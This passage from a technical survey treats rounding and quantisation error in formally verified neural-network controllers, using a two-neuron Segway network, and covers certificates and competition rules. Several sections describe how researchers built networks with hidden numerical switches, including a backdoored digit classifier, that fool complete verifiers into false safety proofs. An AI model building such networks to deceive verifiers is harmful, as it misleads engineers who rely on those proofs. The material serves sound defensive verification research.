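The Segway network shows why this works. Adding 1,000,000 to its hidden bias and subtracting 744,636 from its output bias leaves the real-valued function unchanged on the verified range, so the proof of conformance still holds. But binary32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the code can now output only multiples of 0.0625. When both inputs are 0.5, it returns 0.5 instead of 0.4925. The worst-case error is about 0.07, nearly as large as the tolerance of 0.085. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such biases, but the recursion above would reveal them because it includes A and B.

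### The corrected condition

The obvious repair would be a Lipschitz constant for the network as the computer runs it, but no such constant exists. Two inputs can be as close together as the format allows and still fall on different sides of a rounding step, which moves the output by a fixed amount. Murray therefore keeps the real-valued L and adds separate bounds for the rounding. Write m̂ for the margin between the computed scores, and let x′ be any input within ρ of x. Then

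m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ρ

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre.

E_centre bounds the rounding error of the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ρ of x. Together, these steps show that the class can't change if

m̂(x) − L·ρ − E_centre − E_ball > 0

for every competing class, provided that no layer overflows. The two error terms come from the recursion for D, with a slightly different last step for the difference between two scores.

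Rounding error enters the argument twice because the argument compares two runs of the same rounded network. It enters the Segway proof only once because that proof compares the rounded network with a formula in real numbers. The theorem covers only classifiers, but its layer bounds also apply to a controller that outputs a quantity, as the figure of 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ shows.

If the recursion is too pessimistic, an engineer can measure part of the error before deployment by running the same network in binary64 on the input x. The difference between the binary32 and binary64 results just before the last layer, plus the small error bound for binary64, is a sound bound for the binary32 error at x. The binary64 run also shows how large the numbers inside the network are, which tightens the bound for the surrounding inputs.

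### What the correction costs

Murray evaluated the corrected check on six networks in binary32. HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 input values, and the two EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certifies.

| Network | ρ | Real arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
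| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The check rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted, and it certified nothing at the usual distances on the three networks with inflated biases. The correction eliminated no certificates in binary64, but no certificate passed the check in 16-bit floating point.

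CIFAR-10 loses 27 percentage points because of its inputs rather than the size of its network. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses just over one point. A CIFAR-10 image is a long vector of 3,072 numbers, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, while the certified distance is small. Width has less effect than the inputs. On the HIGGS task, going from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the loss from 0.4 to 5.9 points, and measurements recovered about four fifths of the loss.

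Murray also compared the method with GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly's own 32-bit analysis certified almost no images on four of five image networks. Murray therefore modified the tool to analyse in 64 bits while accounting for 32-bit rounding in multiplications. The modified version accounts only for 64-bit rounding in additions and ignores the rounding of inputs, which favours GPUPoly. Of the images it correctly classified and certified without accounting for rounding, it still certified 99.6% on MNIST once rounding was included, but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four networks. Murray's method with measurements kept at least 98.3% on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, against 92 to 547 for GPUPoly on a graphics processor. The two methods certify different input regions. GPUPoly's is a box inside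 Murray's ball, which should make its task easier. Murray modified the competing tool himself, but published the changes.

Much of the speed comes from the way the new certifier computes spectral norms. The program by Tobler, Syeda and Murray used exact fractions throughout and took tens of hours to compute the norms for CIFAR-10. The new one does the computationally heavy matrix products in binary64, tracks the rounding error and adds it to the result, so it never underestimates a norm. This takes 19.5 seconds, and the results agree with the exact method's to about ten digits.

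But the new certifier, unlike the older program, comes without a proof of its own code. Rocq has checked the theorems, but the program that applies them is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray says that generative AI helped to write the program, the proofs and the paper, and that he audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. On the three original image networks, the part of the program that assumes real arithmetic reproduces the older program's reference outputs exactly. The part that handles rounding has no verified program to compare it with.

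## Checking quantised networks

Rounding uses almost none of the Segway's tolerance in binary32, but it can use nearly a tenth in 8-bit integers, and in a wider network the worst-case bound can exceed any useful tolerance. An engineer who quantises a controller therefore has to repeat the error analysis or prove the property again for the integer network.

### How 8-bit inference works

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the usual formula for turning a real value v into an integer q:

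q = clamp(round(v/s) + z, lowest, highest).

The integer q then represents the value s(q − z), where s is the scale factor and z is the zero point, the integer that represents 0. The clamp function replaces anything below the lowest integer with the lowest, and anything above the highest with the highest. With s = 1/170 and z = 85, the integers from 0 to 255 cover values from −0.5 to 1. The value 0.333 then becomes 57 + 85 = 142, which represents 57/170, or about 0.3353.

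A quantised neuron multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds the products in a wider integer, the accumulator, which usually has 32 bits. These steps involve no rounding, and in practice the accumulator can't overflow, because that would take more than 65,000 products of the largest possible size. If the inputs have a nonzero zero point, the sum contains an extra constant, which the engineer can subtract from the bias in advance.

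The accumulator counts in units of the weight scale times the input scale, but the next layer expects 8-bit integers with a scale of their own. The code therefore multiplies the accumulator by

M = (weight scale × input scale) / output scale,

rounds the result and clamps it. This step is called requantisation. Processors without a floating-point unit can store M as an integer divided by a power of two. If the zero point is 0 and the lowest integer is 0, clamping also performs ReLU at no extra cost.

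A value outside the integer's range can be clamped, which is also called saturation, or allowed to wrap around. Quantised code often does both, since requantisation normally saturates while the accumulator usually wraps.

### The Segway network in 8 bits

Suppose the Segway's code uses the following scheme, with rounding to the nearest integer and ties going to the even one:

- The inputs and the output are integers from 0 to 255 with a scale of 1/255.
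- The hidden neuron's output is an integer from 0 to 255 with a scale of 1/170, which covers values up to 1.5.
- The weights are signed 8-bit integers with a zero point of 0, and each layer has a scale that turns its largest weight into 127.
- The biases are 32-bit integers in the units of the accumulator.

The hidden weights 1.22838 and 0.132874 become 127 and 14, and the output weight 0.744636 becomes 127. The biases become 3,307 and −3,124. For integer inputs q₁ and q₂, the network computes

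h = clamp(round(0.00644819 × (127q₁ + 14q₂ + 3307)), 0, 255)

y = clamp(round(0.00879491 × (127h − 3124)), 0, 255).

When both normalised inputs are 0.5, they quantise to 128. The hidden accumulator holds 21,355, which requantises to 138. The output accumulator holds 14,402, which requantises to 127, representing 0.4980. The real-valued network outputs 0.4925 for the same inputs.

The width of the accumulator matters even for a network this small. An engineer might use 16-bit accumulators to save memory, but they can only hold values up to 32,767, and the hidden accumulator reaches 39,262 when both inputs are 1. If a Segway with a tilt range of −30 to 30 degrees and motor commands from −100 to 100 leans further and further without rotating, the accumulator wraps around to a negative number at about 21.3 degrees. The hidden neuron then outputs 0, and the command jumps from about 63 to −100.

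### The worst-case error

With 32-bit accumulators, every error in this scheme comes from rounding values to integers. An input can be off by up to half a step, or 1/510, and the hidden neuron's output by up to 1/340. The smaller hidden weight is off by 0.00254, because its value of 0.132874 is rounded to 14 steps, or 0.135412. The largest weight in each layer has no rounding error, because the engineer chose the scale to fit it. The table gives the largest error each source can contribute to the output.

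| Source | Largest effect on the output |
|---|---|
| rounding the two inputs | 0.00199 |
| rounding the weight 0.132874 | 0.00189 |
| rounding the hidden neuron's output | 0.00219 |
| rounding the two biases | 0.00002 |
| rounding the output | 0.00196 |
| **total** | **0.0080** |

This bound is nearly tight. For a tilt of 0.7746 and a rate of 0.9118, the real-valued network outputs 0.7844 and the integer network outputs 202, which represents 0.7922. The error is 0.0078.

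The bound of 0.0080 is roughly 16,000 times the binary32 bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, and 9.5% of the 0.085 tolerance. Adding it to the 0.085001 from the York proof shows that the quantised network stays within 0.0931 of the old controller. The network may well stay within 0.085 too, but the sum doesn't prove it. On the scale of motor commands, quantisation adds at most 1.6 to a tolerance of 17.

This would not be worthwhile for the Segway, because storing its three weights in one byte each instead of four saves only nine bytes. The same scheme with 16-bit signals and weights, and accumulators wide enough to hold the sums, would keep the error below 4 × 10⁻⁵. 8-bit numbers save much more memory and time in large networks, which is why people quantise them.

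### Why a proof doesn't carry over by itself

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) warn in *QEBVerif* that properties verified for a network may not hold once it is quantised. For example, suppose someone has proved that the Segway network's output is at most 0.497 when both inputs are 0.5. This is true of the real-valued network, which outputs 0.4925, but false of the 8-bit network, which outputs 0.4980.

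A property that holds at low precision can fail at a higher one. With 7-bit numbers and an otherwise identical scheme, the same inputs give 63/127, or 0.4961, so the property holds at 7 bits and fails at 8. More bits reduce the largest possible error, but the error for a particular input depends on where the values fall between two integers. An engineer who raises or lowers the precision therefore needs new evidence that the property holds.

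There are two ways to prove a property of the deployed integer network. One is to keep the proof about the real-valued network and add a proved bound on the difference between the two networks, as with 0.085001 + 0.0080. The other is to verify the integer network directly, without using the real-valued one.

### Bounding the difference

The hand calculation for the Segway extends to larger networks. Let E bound the error of the numbers entering a layer and A their size after quantisation. Let S be the largest sum of absolute weights in any neuron of the layer, R the largest sum of absolute rounding errors of those weights, and s the scale of the layer's output. If no value saturates and the biases have 32 bits, the error after the layer is at most about

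E′ = S·E + R·A + s/2.

This takes very little computation, but the term R·A grows with the number of inputs. The quadcopter network of Hegre and colleagues has 15, 64 and 32 inputs in its three layers of weights. Suppose that no signal exceeds 1, the largest weight in every layer is 1, and S is 2. If each weight is off by half a step, R is 0.06 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the bound at the output is about 0.9. If each is off by a quarter of a step, which is the average, the bound is still about 0.46. With the same S, the bound in binary32 was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The true error is probably far smaller because many of the rounding errors cancel, but proving this requires a method that accounts for the cancellation.

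Zhang and colleagues' tool, QEBVerif, checks in two stages whether the difference between a network and its quantised version stays within a required bound. It first computes an interval for the difference, layer by layer. If that interval is too wide to prove the bound, the tool translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a solver. The program represents each rounding step as an integer variable that may differ from the exact value by at most one half. It is equivalent to the original question, so the solver will eventually settle it, but not necessarily quickly.

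Debbas and colleagues try to get better bounds without the solver's exhaustive search. They describe each set of possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of noise terms, each varying between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share a noise term, so the analysis captures how their values rise and fall together, which interval analysis does not. Debbas and colleagues pass one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtract the results.

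Zonotopes can represent weighted sums exactly, but not rounding and clamping, which together form a staircase function with flat ends. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase between two parallel lines. This needs one noise term per neuron, whereas treating rounding and clamping separately would need two. They prove that no closer pair of parallel lines would enclose the staircase. The lines lie half a step above and below the unrounded value unless the neuron's range includes a flat end, in which case they must be further apart.

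In the Segway's output neuron, for example, the value before rounding runs from about −4 to 255 steps over the whole verified range, and ReLU turns the negative part into 0. By the formulas of Debbas and colleagues, the lines then have to allow an error of more than two steps either way, or about 0.009, which is more than the hand-derived bound of 0.0080. Splitting the range into smaller regions reduces this error, because most of the regions contain no negative values.

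Debbas and colleagues tested two versions of their method on the ACAS Xu benchmarks, a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. They compared both versions with the more precise variant of QEBVerif's first stage, which tracks linear relations between neurons. In the two smallest input regions, the version that adds linear constraints to the zonotopes produced error bounds about 70 to 85% narrower on average, in 65 to 80% less time. The gains varied with the number of bits, and QEBVerif's bounds were tighter in larger regions. The version without constraints was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average, and Debbas and colleagues call its bounds competitive.

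A quadcopter network with 96 hidden neurons is smaller than these, so the analysis should be feasible, at least for small regions. Covering the full range of all 15 inputs with such regions would be much harder, because dividing each input's range into ten pieces would produce 10¹⁵ regions.

Adding a bound on the difference, as Murray also does for floating-point numbers, works whenever the original property holds by a margin larger than the bound. It fails for a property like the limit of 0.497 above, where the true value lies within 0.005 of the limit and the error can be 0.008.

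### Checking the integers directly

The Segway network is easy to verify directly. Each of its two inputs has 256 possible values, so there are 65,536 possible input pairs, and a laptop can run the network on all of them in well under a second.

The proof of conformance can also cover real-valued inputs. All the inputs that round to the same pair form a square at most 1/255 wide, and the integer network's output y is constant on that square. The old controller's output, P·x₁ + D·x₂, reaches its lowest and highest values at corners. Comparing y with those two values gives the exact largest error on the square, and the largest error over all 65,536 squares is the exact tolerance of the quantised controller. Unlike Marabou's search over 10,000 cells, this method adds no slack from the width of the squares, and it covers training error and quantisation error together. The comparison should use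 exact fractions or integers so that it adds no rounding errors.

Enumeration stops being practical after a few inputs. Five 8-bit inputs have 1.1 × 10¹² combinations, and 15 have 1.3 × 10³⁶. Larger networks need a solver, classically an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula about bits and integers has a solution. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić presented three techniques to speed up this approach in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). They report that their method beat existing tools by several orders of magnitude on robustness problems. They also concluded that translating the whole network into one formula has its limits, and that future tools should combine the translation more closely with the solving. Debbas and colleagues still describe exact SMT and integer programming methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

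The 2020 report also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this is harder than verifying real-valued ReLU networks, which is NP-complete. The 2020 proof allows properties written in a logic about individual bits, and Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the extra difficulty comes from that logic, not from quantisation itself, as many readers had concluded. They show that if the precision is fixed and the property consists of linear inequalities, as in the Segway's conformance check, verification is NP-complete for quantised networks too.

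So there is no theoretical reason to prefer the real-valued network. Checking either kind of network may also be slow, since solvers for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, tools for real-valued networks have an advantage because the network is linear once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, whereas every neuron in a quantised network still contains a step function with up to 255 jumps.

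A direct proof applies only to the exact integer program, so changing a scale, the way ties round, or the stored value of M means repeating the proof. It need not be repeated for each processor, because integer arithmetic gives identical results on every processor that follows the same steps. The 16-bit integer builds of Valot and colleagues, for example, matched the trained helicopter network bit for bit on all their test samples.

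For a controller with two or three inputs, enumeration is the better choice. With more inputs, it makes sense to bound the difference first and then use an exact solver on the regions where the bound is too loose.

### An integer-valued process model

The York theorems are about real-valued channels, so they do not directly cover an 8-bit controller. One can still use them by treating quantisation as another deviation, which gives conformance within 0.0931. Alternatively, one can build a process model that contains the integers themselves.

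The 2023 semantics of Attala and colleagues allows integers, but it uses the same type, Value, on both internal channels, and 8-bit inference needs at least two types. The channel layerRes carries 8-bit signals between layers, while nodeOut carries products as large as 32,385. If Value were an 8-bit type with saturating operations throughout, the product 127 × 3 would already saturate and the network would be useless. A faithful version of the hidden neuron looks like this:

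```
Edge1    = layerRes.0.1?q → nodeOut.1.1.1!(127 · q) → Skip
Edge2    = layerRes.0.2?q → nodeOut.1.1.2!(14 · q)  → Skip

Collator = nodeOut.1.1.1?a → nodeOut.1.1.2?b →
           layerRes.1.1!requant(a + b + 3307) → Skip
```

The function requant replaces the relu of the original definition. It multiplies by 0.00644819, rounds, and clamps to the range from 0 to 255. The interpreter would also have to convert the normalised sensor readings to integers. The conversion clamps a normalised reading of 1.3 to 255, so inputs beyond the verified range saturate before they reach the network.

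The model also has to specify how values are rounded and what happens when they overflow. Alsmann and colleagues define a fixed-point arithmetic by its total number of bits, its number of fractional bits, a rounding mode and an overflow mode, such as saturation or wraparound. These four parameters are a good checklist for the process model. However, their arithmetic rounds and checks for overflow after every operation, whereas 8-bit inference normally does so once per neuron.

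The order of addition doesn't affect exact integer sums or sums that wrap around, even when the wrapped result is wrong. The York result that internal order doesn't matter therefore holds for the 8-bit network without the caveats that floating-point numbers require. It can fail if additions saturate. In a 16-bit accumulator that saturates at 32,767, 32,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 gives 31,767 from left to right, but 32,000 if the last two numbers are added first. An engineer whose processor uses saturating accumulators should either use a fixed order or prove that no partial sum reaches the limit.

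### Does this make model checking feasible?

FDR can't handle real numbers, so Attala and colleagues used it only on a simplified network without the trained weights. But if the robot computes with 8-bit integers, a model with 8-bit channels can represent its arithmetic exactly, and FDR could check the network with its trained weights.

By a rough count, this is feasible for the Segway network. The model holds at most two 8-bit inputs at once, which gives 65,536 combinations, and later stages hold a single number. With the intermediate steps and both input orders, the total is probably a few hundred thousand states, far below the 10¹² that the cluster version of FDR can handle. A model checker that builds each process separately would prepare the collator for every pair of numbers on nodeOut. There are more than 100 million such pairs, most of which cannot occur. Restricting each channel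 to the 256 products that can occur avoids this.

The specification would also be finite. For each pair of integer inputs, the engineer computes in advance which integer outputs lie within ε of the old controller's output on the whole corresponding square, and the specification permits only those. Conformance within ε then becomes ordinary refinement. A single FDR run would check the values, the order of events and the absence of deadlock, so for this component it would replace Isabelle and Marabou together.

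The approach doesn't scale much further, though. The complete Segway module reads five sensor values, which at 8 bits each have more than 10¹² combinations. Checking the whole module at that precision would thus be infeasible without further simplification, even though its network has only two neurons. Reducing the quadcopter's 15 inputs to two bits each would leave about a billion combinations, but a real quadcopter needs more than four values per sensor, so the result would again be about a different controller.

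## Checking the verifier's arithmetic

The York proof holds only if every "unsat" result from Marabou is correct. Like most verifiers, Marabou probably computes with rounded numbers, so its results can be wrong even for the real-valued network. An engineer can easily catch a false "sat" by running the network on the counterexample that the verifier returns. There is no counterexample to check when the result is "unsat", so the engineer has to trust the program or have it produce more evidence.

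### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs the deployed controller computes.

The Segway network shows the difference. On the verified range, its largest output in real numbers is 0.99928096, when both inputs are 1. If an engineer searches for an output of 0.99928097 or more, a perfect verifier must return unsat. But binary32 code outputs 0.99928099 for these inputs if it adds the products first and then the bias. The verifier's answer is therefore false for a robot that runs this code, although it is correct for the real-valued network. An excess of 3 × 10⁻⁸ doesn't matter on a Segway, but a network with only five trained parameters produced it in ordinary code.

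For the Segway's error budget, Marabou only has to be theoretically sound, because η separately covers the rounding in the robot's code. Anyone who applies a verifier's answer to the robot without adding η needs a verifier that is practically sound.

### When the solver loses a small number

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a verifier that is sound in theory can fail badly in practice. It describes an attack on MIPVerify, which turns a question about a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a general-purpose solver. MIPVerify is complete, meaning that it should always settle the question given enough time.

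The attack relies on the order of addition. In binary64, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴, so evaluating 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ from left to right gives 0. The group built small classifiers whose answer depends on whether the 1 is kept. The deployed network adds its terms in an order that keeps it, but the solver's arithmetic loses it. It's hard to tell where the solver loses it, because commercial solvers rearrange a problem in ways their vendors usually keep secret.

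Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 parameter settings, with weights between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰, and ran MIPVerify with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every problem had a counterexample, but all three solvers always reported that none existed. Weights this large are easy to notice, so the researchers also disguised them. In the disguised networks with the smallest weights, all three solvers still missed the counterexample in at least 92% of cases in every group tested, and with larger weights they missed it in every case.

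The group then hid such a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If one corner pixel is slightly brighter than usual, the modified network shifts the predicted digit by one. For both the original and the modified network, MIPVerify reported that an attacker could change the classification of 4.38% of the test images within the permitted distance, but the correct figure for the modified network was 100%.

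### Misclassified images near the limit

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) also attacked MIPVerify, but they trained their networks in the usual way for robust classifiers and searched for adversarial inputs instead. One network classified MNIST digits and the other CIFAR-10 photographs. They dimmed test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them. Then they searched within the certified distance of each dimmed image for another image that the network, run in PyTorch, classified differently.

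The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Each case paired one of 64 images, 32 from each of two collections, with one of five implementations of the network's convolutional layers.

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
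| direct convolution, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd convolution, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution rearranges the calculation to make it faster, but this makes the rounding errors larger. Winograd convolution was by far the easiest to exploit.

The failures lie close to the boundary between two classes. The final search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class led by less than 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ at the start. In 18 of these, rounding had already changed the class before the search began. The largest starting lead at which it succeeded was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Gurobi works in binary64 and the networks ran in binary32, so most of the discrepancy probably came from the networks. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about practical soundness.

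Incomplete verifiers, which may return no answer, were harder to exploit. One of them, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because it overestimates how much the outputs can change. Jia and Rinard still defeated CROWN with a network built for the purpose. CROWN merges several layers into one and computes new weights for it, so its rounding differs from that of the deployed network, which evaluates the layers one after another.

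### Is any verifier practically sound?

Verifiers that propagate bounds and round them carefully don't have the weakness that Zombori and colleagues exploited. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore targeted theoretically sound verifiers. They claim that none of the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of is practically sound.

Their argument applies even to interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which looks like the safest method available, because outward rounding covers the verifier's own errors but not necessarily the robot's. Suppose a verifier adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 1. A robot that adds the last two numbers first in binary32 gets 0, which lies outside the interval. Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help. In binary64, the interval for 1 + 10⁻⁸ is extremely narrow and excludes 1, which is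 what binary32 code computes.

To test the claim on real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the number format or the order of additions. Such a network behaves normally in real arithmetic but may swap its classes in one particular environment. All the well-known verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The networks use an effect like the one in the neuron with inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, whose output depends on the order of addition. Later layers can react to this difference in output, which depends on the environment. The difference doesn't exist in real arithmetic, so a verifier that assumes real numbers cannot detect it.

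Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation. One reason, already in the 2021 paper by Zombori and colleagues, is that parallel hardware can group and order a sum in exponentially many ways, and the verifier's answer has to be valid for all of them.

This seems too pessimistic for small controllers. Murray's error bound already covers every order of addition, provided the activation function introduces no rounding, which allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid function. The bound also applies to only one number format at a time. Murray counts ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 claim unless a practically sound verifier has to cover every environment in which the network might run. An engineer who knows the robot's processor, compiler and number format doesn't need such broad coverage.

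### What this means for an honest two-neuron network

The most dramatic failures come from networks designed to fail. The 2021 attack used weights of at least 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. The largest weight in the Segway network is 1.23, and no value inside the network exceeds 1.49 on the verified range. These values are too small for rounding to erase any term that matters in a sum. Evaluating the network in binary64 introduces an error of at most about 10⁻¹⁵. A verifier performs many more operations than a single evaluation, but with two neurons it's hard to see how their errors could add up to even 10⁻⁶.

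The York group trained the network it verified, so nobody had a reason to cheat. But when a company buys a controller, the supplier could have designed the network to fool a known verifier. The company should at least look for very large weights and compute a bound on the rounding error, although a disguised network may have no single weight that stands out.

Jia and Rinard's results are more relevant, since they didn't design their trained networks to fail. But they chose inputs at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, where a classifier's output jumps to a different class, and the Segway's output has no such jump. If the verifier's arithmetic were off by 10⁻⁷, the network's true error might be 0.0850011 instead of 0.085001, and the motors would behave the same.

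Rounding errors can cause problems for larger controllers even when nobody designed the network to exploit them. If an engineer feeds a network air pressure in pascals without normalising it, the input is around 100,000, where adjacent binary32 numbers are 0.0078 apart. A verifier that computes in 32 bits would then make errors large enough to matter for a tight property.

For the Segway, the simplest solution is to do without the verifier's arithmetic and calculate the error in exact fractions at the six points where it can be largest.

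### A safety margin in the query

Where a verifier is necessary, the engineer can use it to prove a slightly tighter bound than she needs. To claim a tolerance of 0.085, for instance, she could search for errors of 0.08499 or more. The gap of 10⁻⁵ is about 20 times the largest error that evaluating the Segway network once in binary32 can introduce. The δ of 10⁻⁶ in the York query slightly weakens the proved bound, so it doesn't provide such a margin.

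Solvers also have tolerances, and typically accept a point that violates a constraint by up to about 10⁻⁶. This is usually safe for a proof because it enlarges the set that the solver searches, which tends to produce false counterexamples. A false unsat requires an error that excludes a real solution, such as an upper bound that the program rounded down.

Jia and Rinard warn against relying on margins. They say that no complete verifier that existed at the time could guarantee robustness at a distance of 0.09999, even after certifying it at 0.1. A margin works only if it exceeds the verifier's error, which can be large and which nobody has bounded for most verifiers. They mention that MIPVerify returned NaN for some networks with connections removed.

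Zombori and colleagues suggest an additional check that takes little extra effort: change every weight by a tiny random amount and verify the network again. This hardly affects ordinary networks. For their digit classifier without the hidden switch, relative changes of up to 10⁻⁹ did not alter the verification result for any test image. In the version with the switch, a perturbation permanently disables the switch about half the time. When a change of that size did not disable it, the verifier found a counterexample for 98.3% of the images.

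For the Segway, the same perturbation would change the output by at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. If a result changed after the perturbation, the engineer would know that it depended on numerical details. The check defends against only one kind of attack, and the group expected others to be possible.

### Proof certificates

A better remedy is to make the verifier produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. For ReLU networks, this evidence relies on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable nonnegative numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction. Checking these multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them can take a long search.

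Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the Segway network's output y always stays below 1. The verifier has to rule out y ≥ 1. Where the output neuron is on, three inequalities are enough:

```
x₁ ≤ 1
x₂ ≤ 1
0.91469596968·x₁ + 0.098942763864·x₂ − 0.014357774336 ≥ 1
```

Multiplying the limit on x₁ by 0.91469596968 and the limit on x₂ by 0.098942763864, then combining them with the last inequality, cancels both variables and leaves 1.014357774336 ≤ 1.013638733544. This is false, so no such input exists. Where the output neuron is off, y is 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1. The hidden neuron is always on because its total is never below 0.125424, so it needs no separate cases.

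Marabou's certificates have the same structure, as *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains. Each is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a ReLU into its two cases. Each leaf contains the multipliers for a contradiction, and the nodes can also contain proofs of intermediate bounds such as the 0.125424.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof production to Marabou. Some of the certificates in their tests were incorrect, probably because of numerical instability, although the unsat results were right. The certificates also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts. This could matter because preprocessing is a natural place to establish that a neuron is always on, and a mistake there would make every later step a proof about the wrong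 problem.

The checker also needs reliable arithmetic, but the one built into Marabou is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point numbers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run programs. The new checker reads Marabou's proof from a file, rebuilds the proof tree and checks every node in exact arithmetic. Its developers later proved properties of the checker, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The same paper notes that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees will soon face the problem of missing certificates.

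Two proposals from December 2025 would allow any solver to produce the evidence. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) specifies certificates made of fractions and proves that a contradiction in d dimensions never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The Segway example has two variables and uses three nonzero multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The solver does not have to be accurate, because a bad certificate fails the check.

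The York group has proposed this remedy but doesn't report having applied it to the Segway. Attala and colleagues write that Marabou can produce a certificate automatically, that other solvers could help to reconstruct it in Isabelle, and that this "would constitute progress" towards connecting the two programs. The Isabelle proof currently relies on Marabou's unsat results without checking them. Producing the certificates would be a modest task for a two-neuron network, even with 10,000 cells.

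A checked certificate would still apply to the real-valued network, so the engineer would have to add η as before. It also would not show whether the query was the right one, for example whether it covered all 10,000 cells or only those on the diagonal.

### Exact solvers and outward rounding

The verifier could also run the whole search in exact fractions. Jia and Rinard expected this to be too slow for large networks. They added that the program that translates the network for the solver would also have to be exact, and that the result would apply only to a network that computes exactly. They knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact computation. This last objection matters much less for a small controller with a separate bound η.

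Outward rounding takes much less computation. It gives theoretical soundness if the verifier applies it throughout, including when deriving the solver's constraints from the network. For practical soundness, Jia and Rinard advise developers of verifiers to state which implementations of a network their results cover, because a faster convolution algorithm or a 16-bit accelerator can invalidate a bound.

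Developers don't always make clear whose rounding errors a soundness claim covers. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates sets of possible values through the network. Its developers state in the competition report *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it maintains "floating-point soundness". They don't specify in their short description whether they mean only PyRAT's own rounding or also that of the deployed network, so an engineer who wants to use PyRAT for a robot should ask them.

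### Numerical tolerance at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, must decide which answers are wrong even though all the arithmetic involved is slightly inexact. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two verifiers disagree, the one that answered "sat", meaning that a counterexample exists, must provide a valid one. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers ignored the outputs that verifiers listed in their counterexamples and recomputed them with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks.

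Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP allowed counterexamples to violate the specification by a small fixed amount. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that loosening the constraints changes the property being checked, so one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the looser version.

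The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output satisfies the original constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any unsat answer. If the output misses them by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against other verifiers.

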